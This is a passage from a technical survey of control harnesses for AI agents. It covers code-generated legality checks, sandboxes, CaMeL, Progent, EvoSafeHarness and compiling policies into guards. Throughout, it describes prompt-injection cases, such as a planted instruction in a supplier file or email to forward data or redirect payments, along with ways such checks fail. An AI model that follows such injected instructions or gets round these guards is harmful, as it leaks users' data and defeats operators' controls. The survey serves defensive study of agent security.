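2. A critic receives up to five of the failed moves with their error messages and combines the errors into feedback.
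3. The model rewrites the code. If `is_legal_action` approved a move that the game then refused, it revises both functions. If that function had correctly called the move illegal, it revises only `propose_action`.
4. The system keeps the earlier versions and chooses which one to improve next by Thompson sampling, a method that favours the versions with the most legal moves but sometimes tries the others.

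The process ends when every move is legal or the time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.

During play, the language model chooses a move and `is_legal_action` checks it. If the function rejects the move, the model gets a warning and chooses again. The function works like a gate in front of a refund tool, except that a model wrote `is_legal_action` from feedback.

In test runs with new random seeds, every move was legal in all 145 games. But Lou and colleagues also report that illegal moves got through in seven of the 16 one-player games that the model played with the harness checking its moves, so the claim in the paper's summary that the harness "prevents all illegal moves" is too strong. In a sliding-tile puzzle, 96.59% of moves were legal, up from 84.70% without the harness. One possible reason illegal moves still got through is that the model tries moves that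 `propose_action` never suggested during training, so the check had no chance to learn from them.

A legal-move rate also doesn't measure how many legal moves the check refused. A check that allowed only one safe opening move would get a perfect rate. The game results make it unlikely that this check refused many legal moves, because the harness helped the model win. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In one-player games, Flash's average score rose from 0.673 to 0.745 with the harness, compared with 0.707 for Pro.

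Lou and colleagues also tested a version in which the code makes every decision and no model runs during play. They changed the training score so that a run with an illegal move earned zero and any other run earned 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the game's own reward between 0 and 1. After an average of 89.4 rounds, the resulting programs made only legal moves in the 16 one-player games and scored 0.870 on average, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

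The average combines very different results across kinds of game. The programs did much better at the sliding-tile puzzle (0.597 against 0.183) and a peg-jumping puzzle (1.000 against 0.429), but much worse at a game of choosing between uncertain payoffs (0.459 against 1.000). They won three games, lost five and tied eight. The GPT-5.2 average comes from only five runs per game. Lou and colleagues didn't attempt two-player games this way, because a program would need to reason about its opponent.

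These results depend on the game rejecting every illegal move immediately, and on the program being able to lose a thousand games without hurting anyone. A shop doesn't offer these conditions, since its refund tool will refund an order that arrived last spring and return no error that could be used to correct the code. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the same method could learn the rule about payment methods, which the tools enforce, but not the baggage allowance, which appears only in the policy.

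If the shop had a function that reliably identified refunds that break the policy, it could use that function as its gate and skip the training. Lou and colleagues also left out nine games in which players act through free conversation, such as Mafia, and customer service is more like those games than like chess.

### Keeping some steps in prose

Few real tasks can be done entirely in code. The refund assistant may need to read a complaint, decide whether it describes damage, look up the order, pay the refund and write an apology. Code can look up the order and pay the refund, but the other steps need a model.

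Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, keep the two kinds of step apart. A plan in their language is a set of small steps, and each one declares what it produces, what it does and what it may read. A step for summarizing a complaint would look like this:

```text
<- summary
    <= summarize the complaint
    <- customer message
```

The step receives only the customer's message, so card numbers from an earlier step can't appear in the summary. Steps that create new content call a model, while steps that only select, group or repeat data run as ordinary deterministic code. A reviewer can therefore tell which results could differ if the program runs again.

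A compiler turns a natural-language instruction into such a plan in four stages, and a person can review it after each one. The compiler also produces a plain-English version for people who don't read the notation. Guan and colleagues caution that "compilation validates structure, not intent", so a plan that pays the refund before reading the complaint could compile without an error.

The evidence for NormCode is thin, consisting of two demonstrations by Guan and colleagues. In one, NormCode ran its own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps. In the other, it added numbers of up to 150 digits without a mistake, but Python did the final arithmetic. Separating the steps is a good idea, but Guan and colleagues have not measured its benefit by comparing NormCode with simpler methods.

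RunAgent keeps the whole plan in prose and adds a few keywords. `IF` marks a condition, `GOTO` jumps to another step, and `FORALL` repeats a step for each item in a list. Writers can also put `PYTHON`, `LLM` or `TOOL` in front of a step to say how the system should carry it out. If a step has no such label, a model decides how to carry it out.

The keywords make a plan look more like code than it is. In the step "IF the order arrived more than 30 days ago, refuse the refund," the software reliably recognizes the `IF`, but a language model judges whether the condition is true. The comparison of dates is therefore as uncertain as it would be in a prompt, even though the sequence of steps is fixed. A careful writer would put the comparison into a separate `PYTHON` step.

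RunAgent also has a model derive constraints from the task and check each result against them. One model call explains whether the result breaks a constraint, and a second turns that explanation into a verdict. If a step fails, the system retries it up to a set number of times, then asks a model for an answer and accepts it without checking. The plan therefore always finishes, but with unchecked answers for the hardest steps. A refund desk should instead withhold the refund if a step still fails after its retries.

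Srivastava and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 calendar-scheduling problems, all with GPT-4o:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a plan in the prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 58.3% |
| RunAgent without constraint checks | 75.4% |
| RunAgent | 81.1% |

The model did worse when given a plan as text, but much better when software ran the same kind of plan step by step. The constraint checks helped less than the step-by-step execution. On trip planning, RunAgent raised GPT-4o's score from 3.07% to 14.73%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.75% without RunAgent. These models are all old, and newer ones may need less help following a plan.

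*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* argues for writing procedures in readable text instead of code, which would let a shop manager change them without a programmer. But a model would have to interpret the text on every run, which brings back the variation between runs that code is supposed to remove. The shop is probably better off using code to pay refunds, but it can leave the instructions for the apology in prose.

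### What a reader can learn from the program

Suppose the model writes this program for the shop:

```python
for order in delivered_orders(customer):
    if ask_model("Did this arrive broken?", order.complaint) == "yes":
        issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
```

A manager who reads these lines can see that the program checks every delivered order, including ones from three years ago. It reads the complaint before it pays, refunds the full price, and doesn't require approval for refunds above $50. She can object to any of this before the program pays any refunds, which she couldn't do with an agent that decides on each call as it goes.

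She can see from the program which question the model will get and what happens after a "yes", but not what `ask_model` will return for "the lid was a bit scratched". To find out, she would have to test the question on real complaints or record the answers as the program runs. The robot program has the same kind of uncertainty. Its code shows that the robot will stack the cups, but `parse_obj` uses a model to determine what counts as a cup.

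She also can't learn why the model chose the full price over a partial refund. Fu and colleagues point out that a model's internal reasoning is not itself code, even when the model produces code. Asking for an explanation only produces more generated text. In an example from Liang and colleagues, someone asks a robot why it stopped, and the model writes a line that makes it say "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." The answer is correct, but the only evidence for it is the loop in the earlier program, which made the robot move until it detected a banana.

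Reading the code exposes assumptions that would stay hidden in a model. One of the programs from *AutoHarness* plays Minesweeper and contains the line `total_mines_on_board = 10`, which is common for an 8×8 board, according to a comment in the code. The program uses this number to estimate the risk of squares that have no clues beside them, so its guesses would be inaccurate on a board with more mines. Anyone who knows the game can spot this, but only by reading well over a hundred lines of code.

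### Sandboxes and permitted functions

A generated program can do anything the system it runs on allows. If the shop runs it on an ordinary server, a mistaken or malicious line could delete files, read customer records or send them elsewhere. Developers therefore run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to files, networks or passwords beyond what the task needs.

Liang and colleagues used a light version of this. Before running a program, their software rejects it if it contains an import statement, a name that begins with two underscores, or a call to `exec` or `eval`. Imports would bring in libraries that can control the computer. Names with two underscores can give access to Python's internals. `exec` and `eval` run text as new code, which the check would not have inspected. The software then runs the program with a list of the functions it may use, such as `get_pos`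 and `put_first_on_second`.

This is enough for a laboratory but would not stop a determined attacker. Python normally makes its built-in functions available even when a developer supplies such a list. These include `open`, which can overwrite a file and needs no import. A developer can remove the built-in functions, but it is hard to think of every dangerous one. A sandbox enforced by the operating system is safer because it blocks access to the file itself, whatever the code looks like.

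Asking a model to be careful is a much weaker safeguard than restricting what its code can do. The prompt in *AutoHarness* tells the model to produce only code that is safe to execute, and RunAgent has a model judge whether the generated Python is valid. Both may catch accidental mistakes, but neither can prevent a program from doing harm once it runs. Fu and colleagues distinguish the code that an agent writes during a task from the tools, sandboxes and permission limits that developers provide. Sandboxes and permission limits work only if the agent can't edit them.

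A sandbox also needs limits on time and movement. A robot told to move right until it sees an apple will keep moving if there is no apple. RATs stops each program after 180 seconds. On the real robot arm, Liu and colleagues put separate software between the programs and the hardware, and it rejected any command that would take the arm outside its permitted area.

The list of permitted functions should be short. The refund program needs to look up orders, query a model and issue refunds. It doesn't need to change a customer's address or export the order database, so the shop should leave those functions out. But a program can still misuse a function it needs. A sandbox that permits `issue_refund` would let the program refund every order a customer has ever placed, so each call to `issue_refund` still has to pass the gate.

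## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

An agent that reads a supplier's email and then decides what to do next may follow an instruction that an attacker hid in the email. If the agent writes its whole program before it opens the email, the hidden instruction can't change the program. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system based on this idea.

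CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing any outside data. The quarantined model reads the outside data and extracts values from it but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls, checking a rule before each one.

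*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) traces the two models to Simon Willison's earlier "Dual LLM" pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that separating the models protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. CaMeL's interpreter therefore also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.

### One request, line by line

Suppose a buyer at the shop tells an assistant, "Send notes.txt to the address in supplier.txt." The planning model sees only that sentence and the list of tools, and might write:

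```python
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
page = read_file("supplier.txt")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address", page, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting notes", body=notes)
```

`ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, and `EmailAddress` restricts its answer to something in the form of an email address. As the program runs, the interpreter attaches a source label to each value:

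| Line | Value | Source label | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `notes` | notes.txt, which the buyer wrote | Yes |
| 2 | `page` | supplier.txt, which came from outside | No |
| 3 | `address` | supplier.txt, through the quarantined model | No |
| 4 | `"Meeting notes"` | The program itself | Yes |

Before line 4 sends anything, the interpreter runs the rule for `send_email`. CaMeL's rules are Python functions, and this one follows a rule for password changes that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce:

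```python
if is_trusted(kwargs["to"]):
    return Allowed()
return Denied("The address does not come from the user.")
```

The interpreter denies the call, and would do so even if the address were genuine, because the label records only where the address came from. The shop could have the software show the buyer the address and ask for confirmation. It could also mark supplier.txt as trusted, but then anyone who can edit that file can choose where the notes go.

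Suppose an attacker edits the file to add an instruction to send out the customer list as well. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can't call a tool. Its answer can only fill the variable `address`, and no line of the program sends a customer list. Replacing the supplier's address with another one would be a more effective attack. The program would then run as written, and only the rule on line 4 would keep the notes from reaching the attacker.

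### What the design guarantees

Text that the agent reads after planning can't add, remove or reorder the lines of the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a related result for a small formal language that can model CaMeL's labels. In that language, changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. In the paper's worked example, injected text can't alter the subject or body of an email, but the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label. The proof covers the formal language, not CaMeL's software. Tallam and Miller note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that the evidence for the software comes from benchmarks.

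Even with this guarantee, untrusted text can influence which branch a program takes. The shop's refund program pays whenever a model answers "yes" to "Did this arrive broken?" A customer can't make that program export the order database, but can still get a refund by writing a complaint that leads the model to answer "yes."

CaMeL also can't correct a plan that misunderstands the request or a rule that permits too much. If the rule for `send_email` accepted any address from supplier.txt, the attacker's address would pass even though CaMeL had labeled it correctly. CaMeL would also accept a false value anywhere the rules permit a true one.

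The design treats the user's request as trusted, so a harmful request leads to a harmful plan. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested its own port of CaMeL on five models in a benchmark that includes direct attacks. On average, 44.3% of those attacks succeeded with the port, compared with 50.9% with no defence. The port didn't help in the telecom tasks, because the harmful actions used ordinary customer-service tools.

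Tallam and Miller point out two further gaps. The rules govern only what goes into tools, so a summary can still repeat an attacker's instruction, and the person reading it may follow it. Information can also leak through the program's behavior. If a loop makes one web request for each item in a confidential list, anyone who can see the requests can count the items.

### The cost in completed tasks

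According to Yu and colleagues' account of the original results, CaMeL's headline configuration completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. Across the six model configurations in the main evaluation, task completion fell by 3 to 32 points, and for some models no attack succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the task performance "comparable", which is fair for a loss of 3 points but not for 32.

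Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacker present. Their counts show where the tasks were lost:

| Environment | Tasks | Completed | Plan ran but didn't do the job | Blocked by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 28 | 5 | 7 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. A stronger planning model would probably complete some of the travel tasks that failed. It would help less in Slack and banking, where the rules caused most of the failures, because a better plan doesn't change where an account number came from. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so some of the failed plans may not be due to its design.

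The comparison by Li and colleagues does include undefended agents. Every run in it contains an injection:

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL port | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 76.7% | 51.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.3% | 33.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

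For DeepSeek V4-Pro, a shop might well accept losing 21 points of task completion to stop attacks that otherwise succeed more than half the time. GLM-5.2 resisted every attack in this test without the port, so the port lowered its task completion by 46 points with no measurable security benefit. All three losses are larger than the 7 points in CaMeL's headline configuration, and GLM-5.2's is larger than any in the original evaluation. The port itself may be partly responsible, since Li and colleagues built it to compare with their own system.

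### Objections to CaMeL

The most serious objection is that a fixed plan can't handle some tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever Alice's latest email requests, the planning model has to write the program before the agent reads the email. It can include branches for cases it foresees, such as whether a complaint mentions damage, but not for an arbitrary to-do list.

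Li and colleagues measured this on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which some third-party instructions are legitimate. The three models completed between 70.0% and 76.7% of the tasks without a defence, and none with the CaMeL port. There is no good way to fix this within CaMeL's design, because letting the planning model read the email and write a new program would give up the guarantee. CaMeL suits requests that a user can spell out in advance.

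Tallam and Miller object to the burden of writing rules. Every tool needs its own Python function, and a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They recommend a dedicated rule language with shared modules, so that a rule such as "share only within the company" needs writing only once. They also propose matching the checks to the risk:

- Reading public or openly labelled data needs only a basic source check.
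- A change within the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if any value is untrusted.
- Sending email, moving money and other actions that are irreversible or visible outside need the full checks and a stronger form of approval.

The tiers would probably reduce false blocks, but Tallam and Miller don't test them on CaMeL. The burden is also modest for a small system. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 CaMeL rules for the tools that change something in AgentDojo's four environments.

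The second model adds cost and delay. Tallam and Miller suggest reusing known plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with an ordinary parser when a file has a fixed format. If supplier.txt always had the address on a line beginning "Email:", a few lines of code could extract it, though the address would still be labeled untrusted.

Tallam and Miller's remaining objection is that Python is hard to analyse before it runs. A variable can change type, an error can change which code runs next, and a program can inspect and alter itself. They would replace Python with a small language built for security analysis.

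*CaMeLoT* answers much of this objection without replacing the language. CaMeL already accepts only a restricted subset of Python, which excludes features such as arbitrary `while` loops. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to translate a plan into a finite-state machine, a diagram with a state for each step and arrows for the possible next steps. A model checker, a program that examines every path through the diagram, then tests rules such as this one:

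```text
AG(call_send_email -> recipient_trusted)
```

`AG` means "in every state on every path", so the line requires a trusted recipient wherever the plan calls `send_email`. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. The request to send notes.txt therefore fails this check before the assistant opens either file. The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can try to repair the program a limited number of times.

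This covers 22 of the 28 rules. Others depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those rules then. The translation also assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, which can make the checker reject a safe plan.

The checker can handle rules about a whole plan, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer" or "resolve or escalate every ticket you open". CaMeL can't easily express these rules because its own apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately made seven plans unsafe. The checker caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result confirms that the checker works but is little evidence of how often such plans occur.

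### Writing permissions for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but restricts the tool calls it may make. A language model writes a permission policy from the user's request, and ordinary software checks each call against the policy and blocks any that no rule allows.

One of their examples is the kind of request that CaMeL can't plan in advance. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

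1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes adding permission to read email, look up the Slack account and post messages. Someone has to approve these additions.
3. The lookup shows that the account name is `alice`. The model restricts the Slack rule to messages to `alice`, and the change takes effect immediately.
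4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox. If the model falls for it and proposes permission to send email, the software recognizes an addition and holds it for approval.

The software must reliably distinguish policy changes that add permissions from those that restrict them. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ counts as a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, searches for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If a refund limit changes from $50 to $40, no such call exists, but if it changes to $60, the new policy allows a $55 refund that the old one didn't. Shi and colleagues use the term monotonic confinement for the resulting guarantee that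 the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The researchers had the software approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore couldn't stop anything, and the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The rate was 2.5% when the initial policy was left unchanged, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so a reviewer wouldn't be questioned constantly.

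Yu and colleagues re-ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks to compare it with their own system, NOMOS. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but task success without an attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Because there were only 16 tasks, the true drop in task success could plausibly be from 4 to 31 percentage points. They used Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer, which may explain part of the difference from Shi and colleagues' result.

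The 16 attacks that still succeeded all came from requests that don't name the account to pay. Nine came from a request to pay a bill "like last month", three from a request to pay the bill in a text file, and four from refunds to someone in the transaction history.

When the policy writer receives "pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", it can tell that the agent needs `send_money`, but it has no account number to put in the rule:

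```text
allow send_money when recipient = ?
```

If the rule allows any recipient, the agent can pay the attacker, but if it allows none, the agent can't pay the bill. The policy writer could wait until the agent has opened the file, but the attacker's account number may be in the same file as the real one. CaMeL has the same problem with the address in supplier.txt. Users can solve the problem for both systems by typing the account number into the request, but then they are doing part of the assistant's job.

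A rule from a standing policy document, such as Yu and colleagues' limit on payees, doesn't depend on how the user words the request. That limit blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in these tasks.

### Searching for a defence by trial and error

Li and colleagues doubt that one fixed design can suit every model and job, so their system, EvoSafeHarness, searches for a separate defence for each combination. Each defence consists of written instructions and a program that can inspect, rewrite or block tool calls. The defence doesn't have to fix the plan in advance, although the search starts with principles from CaMeL and another published defence.

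The search repeats four steps:

1. A designer model, Claude Opus 4.8 by default, reads a description of the job and the records of earlier attempts, then writes or revises the defence.
2. A critic model reviews it without seeing the test tasks. It looks for rules that an attacker could evade by renaming a file or rewording an instruction, and sends them back for revision.
3. The software checks that the code loads and tries it on a few tasks. It drops clearly inferior versions and runs the others on the full set of search tasks.
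4. An analyst model sorts the successful attacks and failed tasks by cause, and the designer uses this in the next round.

When the search ends, the system keeps the version whose task success minus attack success is highest, so a defence that refuses everything scores badly.

On AgentDojo tasks that the search hadn't used, agents with the resulting defences completed 82.8% of tasks on average, compared with 71.5% for undefended agents and 41.0% for agents with the CaMeL port. No attacks succeeded against the resulting defences. A defence can raise task success because every run includes an injection, and a hijacked agent often abandons the user's task. GLM-5.2, which resisted the attacks without help, completed 79.3% with or without the defences. Agents with the same defences also completed 75.0% of AgentDyn tasks with no successful attacks, although the search hadn't used those tools.

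The zero was measured on a fixed set of attacks, whereas CaMeL's limit on control flow also holds for attacks not yet written. On another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, Li and colleagues tested a defence for GLM-5.2 against an attacker that revises its text after each failure. The attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% within 16 tries. On a third benchmark, the defence for DeepSeek V4-Flash in a file system reduced the success rate of direct attacks only from 94.3% to 74.3%.

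The search produced some programs that check actions in sensible ways. In one finance task, injected text turned an order to buy 45 shares into a sale. The program did not detect the injected text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy. Another program lets the agent sell an asset or pay an outside account, but not both, because together the two actions can empty the user's account.

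The critic matters because a model can write code that passes the tests for the wrong reason. In a telecom search without the critic, the designer protected personal data with a rule that covered only two named tools, `query_customer` and `query_account`. The rule scored well on the search tasks, but any other tool that could read the same data would have bypassed it. Across three searches without the critic, scores on new tasks were on average 19.5 points lower than with it, although scores on the search tasks were as good or better.

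The choice of model to design the defences also matters. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent in three kinds of job, an average of 5.2% of attacks succeeded against defences designed by GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 17.6% against those designed by GPT-5.6 Terra. Task success was similar, at 86.7% with Sol's defences and 83.3% with Terra's, so measuring task success alone would barely reveal the difference in security.

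## Translating written rules into checks on each action

A shop's policy document changes far less often than its customers' requests. A language model can therefore translate it once, before the agent starts work, and people can examine the result before anything depends on it. Published systems differ in their details, but most of them follow roughly this order:

1. Split the policy into clauses with one condition and one consequence each.
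2. Tie each clause to the tools it governs, and to the arguments or records that hold the facts it needs.
3. Choose a language for the rules.
4. Have the model write each rule.
5. Run automatic checks and return any errors to the model for correction.
6. Store the source sentence beside the rule.

### One rule about car windows

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a compiler for an in-car voice assistant. When the assistant turns on the air conditioning, one rule in its policy requires it to "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%".

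In a first pass, a language model turns this sentence into a record with a number (011), a type and a trigger. The type is "auto-action", one of seven that the compiler uses, and the trigger is the tool `set_air_conditioning`. A second pass fills in the parts that ordinary code needs to run the rule:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Where to read the facts | `get_vehicle_window_positions` |
| Which fields to examine | `window_*_position` |
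| Comparison | `>` |
| Threshold | `20` |
| Action owed | `open_close_window(<item>, 0)` |

The asterisk stands for the name of a window. Suppose the assistant proposes turning on the air conditioning while the driver's window is at 25, the passenger's at 100 and the two rear windows at 0 and 10. Two values exceed 20, so the code fills in the last row twice, giving `open_close_window(DRIVER, 0)` and `open_close_window(PASSENGER, 0)`. The code returns both calls to the model with the readings that justify them, and the model adds the calls to its draft.

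The code compares the threshold with the window positions expected after the draft runs. If the draft turns on the air conditioning and also opens every window to 50%, the code requires the assistant to close them, even if they are all currently shut. If the draft already closes the two windows, the code adds nothing.

The sentence can also mean that if any window is open more than 20%, the assistant should close all of them, including the rear window that is open 10%. The compiled rule leaves that window open. A companion check flags actions on windows that the condition exempts, so it would even flag a draft that closed all four. The compiler's interpretation is probably the one the carmaker intended, but the compiler adopted it without human confirmation.

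The compiler checks the arguments of each action a rule requires against the tool schema. If it can't validate them, it drops the rule's executable part and keeps the rule as advice. This prevents invalid calls but leaves that part of the policy to the model's judgment.

The system is also less strict than a gate for refunds should be. Besides the compiled rules, it has 25 other checks, such as confirming that any location the assistant uses came from an earlier tool result. If one of these checks crashes, the system ignores it. If a draft still breaks a rule after a fixed number of revisions, the model gets one more try, and the system releases the result without checking it.

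Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition on CAR-bench with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. The system solved 53.3% of 30 hidden tasks in all three attempts, compared with 50.0% for the organizers' baseline, a difference of one task. It solved 80.0% at least once, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), up from 82,000 for the baseline, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, which is a long wait for a driver who wants to turn on the air conditioning.

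### Splitting the policy and finding the tools

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, an IBM system that writes one Python guard for each tool. A model first goes through the policy tool by tool. For `cancel_reservation`, for example, it lists the clauses that apply and copies the exact sentences they come from. It then looks for clauses it missed, splits those that join several conditions with "or", and merges duplicates. If a clause needs information the guard won't have, the model sets it aside with an explanation.

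For each remaining clause, the model writes examples of requests that comply with it and others that violate it. Under the airline's 24-hour rule, for example, cancelling an economy booking made 18 hours ago complies, while cancelling one made 36 hours ago without insurance does not. These examples show a reviewer how the model has interpreted the clause, and they later become tests.

Zwerdling and colleagues linked policy sentences to 14 airline tools by hand and compared the model's links with their own. With GPT-4o, 88% of the model's links were correct, but it found only 77% of the researchers' links. They consider the second figure more important because a reviewer can delete a wrong link more easily than notice a missing one. Their review screen therefore shows which parts of the policy have no link to a tool.

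Extra text makes this step harder. Adding unrelated retail policies to the end of the airline document lowered the combined score for correctness and completeness from 0.80 to 0.65. Adding them to the beginning lowered it only to 0.71. A shop that wants checks on refunds should give the model only the refund policy instead of the whole staff handbook.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) splits sentences about who may use which data into separate rules. For example, a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not alter them becomes two rules, each naming both the nurses and the prescriptions. A model then extracts up to six elements from each rule: the decision, the subject, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose. A company can supply lists of valid values, and the pipeline stops if it can't identify the subject, action or resource.

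Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran the pipeline on 485 statements, all from a file of access-control rules. It rejected 96 because it found no clear permission or prohibition in them. They present this as strict filtering that makes the accepted policies more realistic. For a hospital, however, each rejected statement is a rule with no code until someone deals with it. The generated programs deny access by default, so a nurse loses any permission the filter drops. A dropped prohibition does harm only if another rule grants the access.

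### Python, Rego and Cedar

A Python guard can look up its own facts. For the refund assistant, it might look like this:

```python
def guard_issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = get_order(order_id)
    # "Refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days."
    if order.delivered_on is None:
        return "block: not delivered yet"
    if days_since(order.delivered_on) > 30:
        return "block: delivered more than 30 days ago"
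    # "Refunds above $50 need a manager's approval."
    if amount > 50 and not manager_approved(order_id, amount):
        return "block: needs a manager's approval"
    return "allow"
```

Python can express any rule that a program can check. That flexibility also makes rules written in it hard to analyse, because a call to `get_order` could fail, return stale data or change the order.

Cedar is a much smaller language that Amazon Web Services released for rules about who may do what. The same two sentences fit into one Cedar rule:

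```text
@source("Refund policy, sentences 1 and 2")
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
    context.days_since_delivery <= 30 &&
    (context.amount_cents <= 5000 || context.manager_approved)
};
```

A Cedar rule can't query a database, run a loop or remember an earlier call. The shop's software has to calculate `days_since_delivery`, look up the approval and pass both values with each request. If an agent splits a $90 refund into two of $45, this rule allows both. To stop that, the software would also have to pass the amount already refunded.

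Cedar is limited enough that a program can analyse a rule for every possible input. The program can detect a rule that names a field missing from the schema, or one that can never apply because it requires an amount to be both below $50 and above $60. But these checks won't catch a rule that allows 30 days when the shop meant 14.

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. It skips any rule that produces an error. If the delivery date is missing, the rule above doesn't match, and Cedar blocks the refund. A developer might prefer two `forbid` rules, each with its own source sentence, alongside a general permission. But then a missing date would make Cedar skip the 30-day rule and allow the refund, unless the schema requires the date.

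Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a rule engine that works with Kubernetes and many other systems. Rego lies between the other two languages. A Rego rule can check every item in an order, which Cedar can't do for a list of records. Rego also has built-in functions for dates and text.

| | Python | Rego | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up records | Yes | Possible, but the caller usually supplies them | No |
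| Goes through a list of records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembers earlier calls | If a developer stores them | If the caller supplies them | If the caller supplies them |
| Usual checks before use | Types, tests | Style, compilation, tests | Schema, contradictions, rules that can never apply |

Some researchers design a new language instead. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) give each rule a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The manager rule could look like this:

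```text
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_above_50
    !manager_approved
enforce
    stop
end
```

The shop's manager could read this rule without any training, but `manager_approved` is a Python function that a developer or a model has to write. If that function looks for the word "approved" anywhere in the chat, a customer can pass the check by typing the word. The Cedar rule has the same weakness, since `context.manager_approved` is only as reliable as the software that sets it. A reviewer therefore has to read that code as well as the rule.

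### Correcting the first draft

ToolGuard turns its examples into tests before it writes any guard. For each test, the model invents the responses that other tools would give. To test a rule about available seats, for instance, it sets up a flight with two economy seats left and a booking for three passengers. The model then writes the guard, a type checker looks for faulty code, and the software runs the tests. The model keeps rewriting the guard until every test passes or the model reaches a limit on attempts.

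The researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand for the six airline tools that change something. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of the tests when people linked the clauses to the tools, and 75% when a model did. For the worst tool, the guard passed only 54%. GPT-4o's guards passed 31% even with the links made by people. These models are old, but their guards weren't reliable even with the correction loop. Many of the failures came from invented code that stopped a guard before it finished, so it couldn't approve even a proper request.

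Prose2Policy also returns errors from a style checker to the model. It then compiles the rule and runs generated tests. Of the 389 statements it accepted, 371 produced Rego code that compiled. Among these, 98.9% passed the tests that expected a refusal and 82.2% passed the tests that expected access. The 98.9% figure is weak evidence because the programs deny access by default, so a rule that never matches anything would pass the refusal tests.

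Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures on the access tests to the test generator, which handles nested conditions and times of day poorly. They could be right, since only 62.1% of programs passed when fixed rules generated the tests instead of a model. But the passes are uncertain too, because the pipeline builds both the access rule and its tests from the same extracted elements. If the model extracts "doctors" where the policy has "nurses", the rule will let doctors in and still pass its test.

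Mondl and Maisel also check whether the generated rules match the written policy. Their pipeline translates Hong and colleagues' medical policy into Cedar. Ordinary software first builds a schema from the tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the rules, and Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. The model can retry up to three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compares the rules with the policy, and another call to the same model checks its judgment.

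Cedar's tools reliably catch a rule that refers to a nonexistent tool. Only the judge can catch a wrong limit, and it can misread the policy just as the generator did. Mondl and Maisel don't report how many errors either check caught.

### When the guards block too much

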